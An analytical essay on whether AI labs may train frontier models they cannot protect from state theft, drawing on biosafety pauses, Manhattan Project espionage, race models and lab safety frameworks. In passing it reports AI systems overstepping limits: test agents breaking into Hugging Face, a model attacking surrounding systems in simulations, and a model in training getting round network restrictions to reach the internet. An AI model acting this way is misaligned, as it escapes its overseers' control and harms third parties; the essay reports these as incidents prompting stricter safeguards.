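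The US government announced its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a process for reviewing, among other things, whether a laboratory can do the work safely and securely. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

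These pauses are good evidence that "contain first, then proceed" is a workable rule and that scientists will sometimes accept it voluntarily, but they don't support the strict version of the containment premise. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and caused nine known cases and one death. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Governments tightened their rules after such cases, but they didn't close every laboratory that might fail again. In practice, the rule in biology is to make containment proportionate to the danger.

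A virus is in one respect harder to contain than a model, because it can spread by itself once a single person is infected. In other respects, biologists have the easier task. Their laboratories mainly guard against accidents and disloyal staff, while a frontier lab has to worry about foreign intelligence services. A state that wanted the altered flu virus didn't need to steal it, because both teams contained the virus but published their methods in 2012. Their practice is therefore not evidence that anyone has met the containment premise against a state.

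The pauses also required a smaller sacrifice than critics ask of the labs. They stopped a small number of experiments within a large field, and the American ones applied to government funding. A lab that stopped training frontier models would give up its main business.

### What spies took from the Manhattan Project

Many people in AI policy have in mind the precedent of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national AI programme, credits Aschenbrenner's essays with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI into the mainstream. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress urged the government to start such a project.

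The original Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets. Its security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, but Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that they caught no spies there. At least three people at the laboratory were passing information to the Soviet Union. The most important was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who described how to set off a plutonium bomb by crushing the metal with explosives. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American design.

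Estimates of the time this saved are rough:

| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in 1950 | One to two years, from Fuchs alone |
| Estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists in 1994 | About two years, from all the spies |
| Holloway, as reported in 1995 | Months or even years |
| Wellerstein in 2015 | Very hard to put a number on |

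Dean gave his estimate, which appears in the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, less than a year after Fuchs confessed and without access to Soviet records. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) doesn't say whose estimates it used. Holloway, whose view appears in a Carnegie Corporation of New York text (1995), knew the Soviet side far better and gave a wider range. Wellerstein is cautious because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves.

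A delay of a year or two can matter. If Dean was right, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without the theft, after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have approved that invasion without a bomb. FAS argues, however, that the West had little wish to exploit its nuclear monopoly. If so, a longer monopoly might have changed little.

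Stolen weights differ from stolen bomb secrets in how much the thief still has to make. Wellerstein says that most of the work of building a bomb is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the Soviet Union had to work out the bulk of this for itself. By 1951 its project employed more than 600,000 people, according to Holloway, many of them mining or looking for uranium. A hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany reportedly saved them a year on their first experimental reactor, as much time as Dean's lower estimate for Fuchs's spying. The spies stole something like a lab's research know-how, whereas a state that steals weights gets the finished model. It still needs chips to run the model, but it may already own enough for the most dangerous uses.

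A stolen model is also easier to trust than a stolen blueprint, because the state that stole it can find out what it does by running it. When a British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, nobody acted on it at first, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's intelligence chief, suspected a trick.

Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany. Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist had wrongly measured graphite as unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project. Holloway's account suggests other reasons for its failure. German physicists were divided, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the project, named a very small sum when the armaments minister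 asked what he needed.

Anyone who thinks the United States was right to build the bomb has to reject the strict containment premise, because the project created a catastrophic weapon and couldn't protect the design from theft. The project's best defence was that Germany might build a bomb first, and labs now say much the same about their rivals. A supporter of the premise could instead conclude that the project was wrong, and point to the decades of nuclear danger that followed.

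The precedent also suggests a more reasonable meaning for "keep". Wellerstein explains that generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the project, didn't expect secrecy to deny other countries the bomb for ever. They wanted to make it slower and more expensive to get. A lab could also aim for delay. If China would match a model in six to 12 months anyway, the lab mainly needs to protect the weights for that long. But the guards at Los Alamos had no idea that they had failed, which is a warning to any lab that plans to secure its model before building it.

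### Where a threshold should go

Critics of the containment argument say it would forbid almost everything. A thief could use a tanker of chlorine to kill many people, and nobody can guarantee that a university's virus collection is safe from a determined state. Hansson argues that any strict right against risk has the same problem, because it would make human society impossible.

The rule could apply only above a threshold, and several labs' published policies already contain thresholds of some kind, but it is hard to choose one without being arbitrary. Regulators often use probability. Hansson reports that the most common proposals treat a risk of death as too small to worry about below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model, that one such theft in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe kills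 10 million people. The risk to an average person is about 1 in 8 million, which is below both limits, yet the lab has accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths. Limits on the risk to each individual are therefore unsuitable for a danger that would strike millions of people at once.

A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply in advance, but it goes out of date quickly because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

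The model's abilities are a better guide, provided they are judged by what they would add to the thief's own. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon could greatly improve a terrorist group's chances of making one, but a leading state already employs people who know how. Such a model is still dangerous if the state passes it on or guards it badly. For theft by a state, however, the more important abilities are those that would let the state do great harm before its own industry could build a comparable model.

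The most defensible threshold is therefore a model whose theft could cause catastrophic harm that lasts beyond the time the thief would have needed to build a similar one. Most stolen models don't meet this threshold, because the lab soon replaces them and the thief would have had something similar within a year. A model that can do AI research might meet it, because the thief could use it to build a successor, and the thief's advantage might then grow instead of fading. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-1 makes research on better methods 50 per cent faster, so a year's progress takes eight months, and Agent-2 cuts that to four. A shortage of chips would reduce the effect, so the threshold should depend partly on how many chips the likely thief has.

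Hacking ability could also be reason enough not to build an unsecured model, if a state that stole the model could use a few months' advantage to plant lasting access in power grids or military networks. Models may soon be this capable, since GPT-6.2 Astra could already take over AISI's hardened but unmonitored test network.

A lab can test a model's abilities only after training at least part of it, when there are already weights to steal. Before that, it has to rely on forecasts from smaller models, and then on tests during training. Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but Hansson argues that it would be irrational to ignore signs of danger until they amount to scientific proof. A lab whose forecast puts the next model above the line should have the security in place before training begins. If a model proves more capable than expected, the lab can stop training and destroy the files, but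 this removes the danger only if nobody has copied them.

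## The argument for building it anyway

Labs that build a model they can't secure rarely claim that a theft would be harmless. They say instead that holding back would achieve nothing, or would make matters worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Defences of this kind usually combine four claims:

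- Someone else will build the model if this lab doesn't.
- That other developer will guard it less well.
- A lab at the frontier can do good that an absent lab can't.
- The model's defensive uses are worth more than the risk of theft.

A lab could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

### What evidence each claim needs

"Someone else will build it" is a forecast, so it should include a timeframe. A lab is almost replaceable if a rival will have a similar model in two months, but not if the rival needs two years. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The claim is therefore largely true among those labs.

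It is also true of China, after a longer lag, but the length of that lag depends partly on what Americans sell, rent out and build. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. An American lab that held back would also leave Chinese companies with less to distil.

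A lab that claims a rival would guard the model less well has to compare the rival's security with its own. The reviews that the Financial Times reported put Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same level, so neither has much basis for making this claim about the other. The claim is stronger against a company that publishes its weights, as most leading Chinese developers do, because a state can download those weights without stealing them.

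*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the case for being at the frontier on a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices at one company spread to others. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. To make this case, a lab would have to show that rivals adopted practices they would otherwise have ignored, and that this did more good than the lab's own models did harm. Amodei's evidence is his own recollections, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. He also concedes that the effect works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens it as a reason to train the most capable model.

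There is some evidence that AI is useful for defence. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. But we can't tell from the number of repaired flaws how many remain, or whether any of the repaired ones would have let a thief reach the weights. A state that stole a model in its first week could also use it to look for flaws before most organisations had repaired them. And a lab has to show what the new model adds to defence beyond what existing models provide.

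A lab that argues a rival would build the model anyway must also apply that argument to the benefits. If a rival would release a similar model three months later, the lab can say that it brings the danger forward by only three months, but it must then accept that the same is true of the medical discoveries and the security repairs.

### Whether being replaceable removes the wrong

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the excuse that if I don't do something, someone else will. He observed that most people are reluctant to take this excuse seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute if we judge decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences. If the same weapon will be made either way, a scientist who refuses to work on it seems to change only who is paid to do the work.

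One reply is that refusals have side effects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, explains that an act which seems to make no difference may make one if there are "spirals", in which one person's choice influences the next person's. Glover also thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If one lab held back, a second might find it easier to do the same. On this reply, only consequences matter, but the excuse leaves some of them out. The reply therefore fails if nobody follows the lab's example.

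Bernard Williams went further in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), where he imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such research, the colleague replies that the job will otherwise go to a chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. This reply combines two of the labs' claims, that somebody else will do the work and that this person will be worse.

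Williams objected that a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would find it obvious that George should take the job. He thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions and asked George to set aside a conviction he had built his life around. A company doesn't have convictions in that sense, so the argument applies better to the people who work for it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Amodei writes that he too once faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and he decided to stay. Both men acted on their convictions, so an appeal to integrity can't settle which of them was right.

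Refusing is also somewhat self-indulgent if it keeps one person's conscience clear while others suffer for it. If George could slow the research by doing it badly, the people it might kill would have good reason to want him to take the job.

Whether replaceability removes a wrong depends on what made the act wrong. A hired killer can't excuse a murder on the grounds that the client had another killer ready, because the victim has a complaint against whoever fired the gun. Similarly, under the consent argument, if a lab wrongs people by putting them at risk without their agreement, it wrongs them even if a rival would have done the same. The containment argument also applies to replaceable labs. But if building is wrong only because its expected harm exceeds its expected good, a rival's plans matter because they reduce the harm that the lab adds. Sometimes they reduce it enough that building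 is no longer wrong, though this doesn't show that the danger itself is small.

### Two labs and one thief

How much the lab adds to the risk that a state gets a powerful model depends on its rival's security as well as its own. Suppose two labs have equally good models, a state will try to steal both, and success against one lab doesn't change the chance of success against the other. If the chances of theft are p and q, the chance that the state gets at least one model is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

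| Lab A's chance of theft | Lab B's chance of theft | Chance that the state gets a model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% (hardened) | 50% | 55% |
| No model | 50% | 50% |
| 10% (hardened) | 10% (hardened) | 19% |
| No model | 10% (hardened) | 10% |

If lab A abstains while lab B stays careless, the state's chance of stealing a model falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Abstaining therefore makes a real difference, though much of the risk remains. If lab A could instead keep its model and cut its own risk to 10 per cent, it would achieve 20 of those 25 percentage points of reduction and have a fairly good case for building. A lab that can't secure its model has to choose between building, which leaves the chance at 75 per cent, and abstaining, which lowers it to 50.

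Securing both labs does far more than securing one. The first lab to harden cuts the danger by 20 points and the second cuts it by 36, because the thief needs only one success, so securing one lab helps more when the other is already secure. For the same reason, a careless lab does more damage when its rival is careful. If lab B has hardened, adding an unsecured model at lab A raises the danger from 10 to 55 per cent. This is also unfair to lab B, because it wastes most of the protection that lab B has paid for. A lab can excuse its poor security by pointing to its rival's only until the rival improves.

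Real thefts might not be independent, which would reduce what one lab can achieve alone. The labs may depend on the same supplier, and a flaw in its product could let the state into both. In the extreme case, the state steals both models or neither, and the danger is 50 per cent whether or not lab A builds. A state might also respond to lab A's restraint by moving its spies to lab B. If that raised lab B's risk from 50 to 60 per cent, abstaining would cut the danger by 15 points instead of 25.

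The result changes more if the two labs' models would give the state unequal leads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading lab's model would put the state nine months ahead of its own research and the following lab's model three months ahead. Suppose also that the state steals each model as soon as it exists or not at all, and that if it steals both, it benefits only from the better one.

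| What the labs do | Average head start for the thief |
|---|---|
| Both build, each with a 50% risk | 5.3 months |
| Follower abstains | 4.5 months |
| Leader hardens to 10% | 2.3 months |
| Leader abstains | 1.5 months |
| Both harden to 10% | 1.2 months |

If the leader does not build the model, the thief loses more than two-thirds of its head start. The follower would match the leader's model six months later, but the thief's own research would also have advanced by six months, so stealing the follower's model would put it only three months ahead of that research. The follower's restraint achieves little, so "someone else will build it" is a much better excuse for a lab that is behind than for the one in front.

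### When every lab has the same excuse

Each lab can argue that its competitors will go ahead without it, and this argument gets stronger as the number of competitors grows. If five labs each have an independent 50 per cent risk of theft, the state has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If one lab drops out, the chance is still about 94 per cent. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points to the risk, even though the five together make a theft almost certain.

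A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that from other developers' models, and its absolute risk is the whole risk it poses. In this example each lab's marginal risk is 3 per cent and its absolute risk is 50 per cent. Marginal risk is the right figure for a lab that wants to know what its own decision will change. It is a poor standard for an industry, because every lab would meet it and the public would still face the 97 per cent risk.

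Glover used an example to show how a wrong can seem to vanish when many people share in it. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans for lunch. At first each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Later the bandits develop scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, a rule he called the principle of divisibility. The principle suits harms that come in degrees, but it fits model theft less well, because one stolen model is enough to cause the harm.

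Derek Parfit (1984) discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders would not be implicated. If a state steals equally good models from two labs, neither lab can clear itself by pointing to the other theft.

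Parfit's shooters only do harm, though, while labs also produce useful things. His reasoning defeats the excuse that one lab's contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't settle whether the labs together do more harm than good, or what a lab should do when it can't influence the others. A lab may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. That doesn't justify leaving things as they are, because it is also a reason to seek an agreement under which all the labs stop.

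### How labs help to make the race they cite

A lab that forecasts what its rivals will do also influences them through its own conduct. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and describes this as a tension that Anthropic has tried to manage for six years. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is harsher. He says that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and thereby induces others to race on both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

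Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down but make its AI less likely to cause a disaster if the team wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

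Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by d, and it takes precautions s. The nearest rival can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d, which gives it a chance of about s − d of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice if s − d is larger than s(1 − e), or in other words if s is larger than d/e. The leader can therefore stay in front only if:

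s ≤ d/e

In an invented example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader takes half the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a new team joins halfway between the leader and its rival, the lead shrinks to 0.15. The new team doesn't win, but the leader halves its precautions and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, but the calculation also works if their enmities differ. If the newcomer's enmity were only 0.3, the leader could keep its precautions at a half, and the newcomer would do no harm. A lab that enters the race to make it safer should therefore be unusually willing to lose to a careful rival. Amodei might claim this attitude towards other American companies, but he does not have it towards China, since he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

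Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were concerned with accidents, but their reasoning also applies to theft. Security, like safety precautions, slows a lab down, so a lab with a small lead will be tempted to skimp on it. A theft can then reduce the lead to almost nothing, and in their model a leader with no lead takes no precautions at all. However, the model does not include any way for the teams to reach an agreement, and many people in the industry asked for one in 2026.

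### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It stated that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement did not ask for a pause, and the signatories disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a signatory from Google who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

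Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic had committed to only one step on its own, to let independent evaluators work inside the company; the slowdown itself depended on others.

Labs had some legal excuse for not immediately making a pact to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law may forbid. Labs also faced political opposition. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

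Anthropic, at least, slowed little at first and kept releasing models during the autumn. In November the research organisation METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers a whole year, so it can't show what happened after September, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

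On 30 November Anthropic went further and put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. OpenAI had already paused some work on its most capable models in September.

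These steps weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, and although one day's trading proves little, investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as ruinous. The delay may move Anthropic closer to SL4, but SL5 is likely to take years. A lab could accept six weeks without any agreement, so the delay is little evidence of whether a lab would give up its place at the frontier.

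The two companies also made different proposals for joint limits that day. OpenAI wants labs to agree on capability thresholds and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and decided to publish its perplexity figures over time.

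Sharing information about labs' abilities could backfire. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But labs can't enforce a common limit without this information, so sharing it makes sense mainly as part of an enforceable agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

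Amodei proposes a law under which government agencies or licensed testers could block the training or use of a model they judged too dangerous. Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. But if an enforceable law of the kind Amodei describes set high standards for weight security, it would make a lab's rivals secure their models, which the lab can't achieve by its own restraint. A lab that says it can't stop alone has good reason to support such a law, and its excuse is much weaker if it opposes the law or works to dilute it.

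## What company policies and laws require on the security of weights

The main American and European laws on frontier AI do not forbid a lab to train a model on the grounds that a state could steal it, and neither do the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Most of these rules require a lab to protect its weights, but they let the lab decide which attackers it must be able to stop. A lab can therefore comply while knowing that a determined intelligence service would probably get in.

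### The rules compared

Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and describes what the lab will do when a model acquires one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every developer whose policy METR studied in 2024 promised to protect the weights of more dangerous models from more sophisticated thieves.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with policies that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) published in 2025. It also covers the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

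| Rule | Who must follow it | What triggers it | Attackers to resist | States included? | If the lab falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" abilities | External and internal adversaries | Not named | No release at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies stricter standards |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Listed dangerous abilities | Depends on the RAND level, from SL2 to SL4 | Only at SL4 | The levels are recommendations |
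| Meta | Meta | Ability to help cause a catastrophe | Not named | Not named | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | xAI | No threshold for security | Motivated attackers other than states | No | No duty to stop training |
| EU Code | Companies that sign it | Usually, training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Outsiders other than states, insiders, and others the company expects | Only if the company expects them | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
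| California | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Internal or external parties | Not named | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Not named | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind. For High models, it promises layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. A lab might promise much the same measures whether it was trying to stop criminals or a state. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the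 framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards should provide.

Google DeepMind's framework is more specific, because it uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. It doesn't recommend SL5 for any ability, although a lab at SL4 couldn't expect to stop a leading state's top-priority operation. Google also warns that one company's security will do much less good if others don't adopt similar measures.

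In August 2025 xAI claimed only that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief that wasn't a state, which is still a clearer claim than OpenAI's. Meta's 2025 framework promises protection against theft at the highest level of risk, as far as that is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition lets Meta omit protection that is feasible but that it considers too expensive.

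*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so known solutions exist for many of the gaps. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say.

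These scores measure what companies have written down. A lab may have excellent security despite a vague framework, or it may ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues also admit that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their results are better evidence that outsiders can't hold labs to their frameworks than that the labs are careless.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk could be hard to meet for theft. In the earlier example with two labs, a hardened lab that relaxed its defences to match a careless rival would raise the state's chance of getting a model from 55 to 75 per cent. The condition would be easier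 to meet if the rival had published the weights of an equally capable model, because a state could then download them.

### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks that use them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published this rule in April 2025, it had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

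On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, set out new requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and encryption and other protection for weights. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

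OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the state of the pauses on 18 August:

- OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
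- Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, but "a significant number of workloads" remained paused.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra, and did so on 3 September.

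The evidence for that judgement was about people misusing Astra and Astra acting without permission. In OpenAI's tests of whether the model could be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't discuss theft of the weights, which would defeat both OpenAI's monitoring and these refusals.

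According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (the copies saved during training) and tightened access to them to protect against theft. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but it gives less protection if an intruder controls a computer that decrypts the weights to run the model.

### Whether OpenAI followed the rule

Read literally, the rule requires a stop to all development of a Critical model until a Critical standard exists, but OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new requirements.

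OpenAI can defend this in two ways. In August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed this, the new requirements were in place. It can also argue that writing those requirements counted as specifying a Critical standard, since the framework doesn't say the standard has to be public. Both readings are plausible. But if the halt applies only after confirmation, a lab can avoid it by continuing to train a model while it finishes the tests. And if a standard can be private, nobody outside the lab can tell whether it is strict enough.

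OpenAI also released its first Critical model before publishing a Critical standard, missing its own target of updating the framework beforehand. The published security controls covered only High models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI didn't break a promise, since it had said only that it "expected" to make the update.

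OpenAI arguably followed part of the rule and reinterpreted the rest. The rule required it to halt development until there was a standard. OpenAI treated this as a duty to halt only work that fell short of a standard it was still putting in place. Development did slow, and OpenAI says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the framework was not the only cause, because the two-week pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had always meant to act if abilities outran "safety and alignment".

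OpenAI also judged its own compliance. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can overrule them. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

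The rule has a more basic weakness as protection against theft, because OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing it, after the weights existed but before the Critical requirements did. If a state had copied the weights in July, it could have obtained a Critical model without OpenAI having broken its framework. The later requirements also didn't specify an attacker. If OpenAI was still at or just below SL3 three months after the release, as the Financial Times reported, it was selling access to a Critical model that a leading intelligence service might have been able to steal in a routine operation.

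OpenAI's practice has become stricter since then. On 20 September a model in training got round the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI argues for training frontier models without live internet access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI cut off internet access to contain its models. This should also make the weights harder to steal, although the computers that serve customers still have to be online.

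### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by describing modest protection and providing it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what would count as violating a framework. The maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, let alone a newer model.

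OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a lab can meet these requirements. It lists encryption, approval by more than one person for access to weights, staff screening and default limits on outgoing connections, but it doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable. It assesses that risk for released models, and for some internal models if they might get round human oversight. OpenAI could therefore leave out an unreleased model, although a state may want such a model most.

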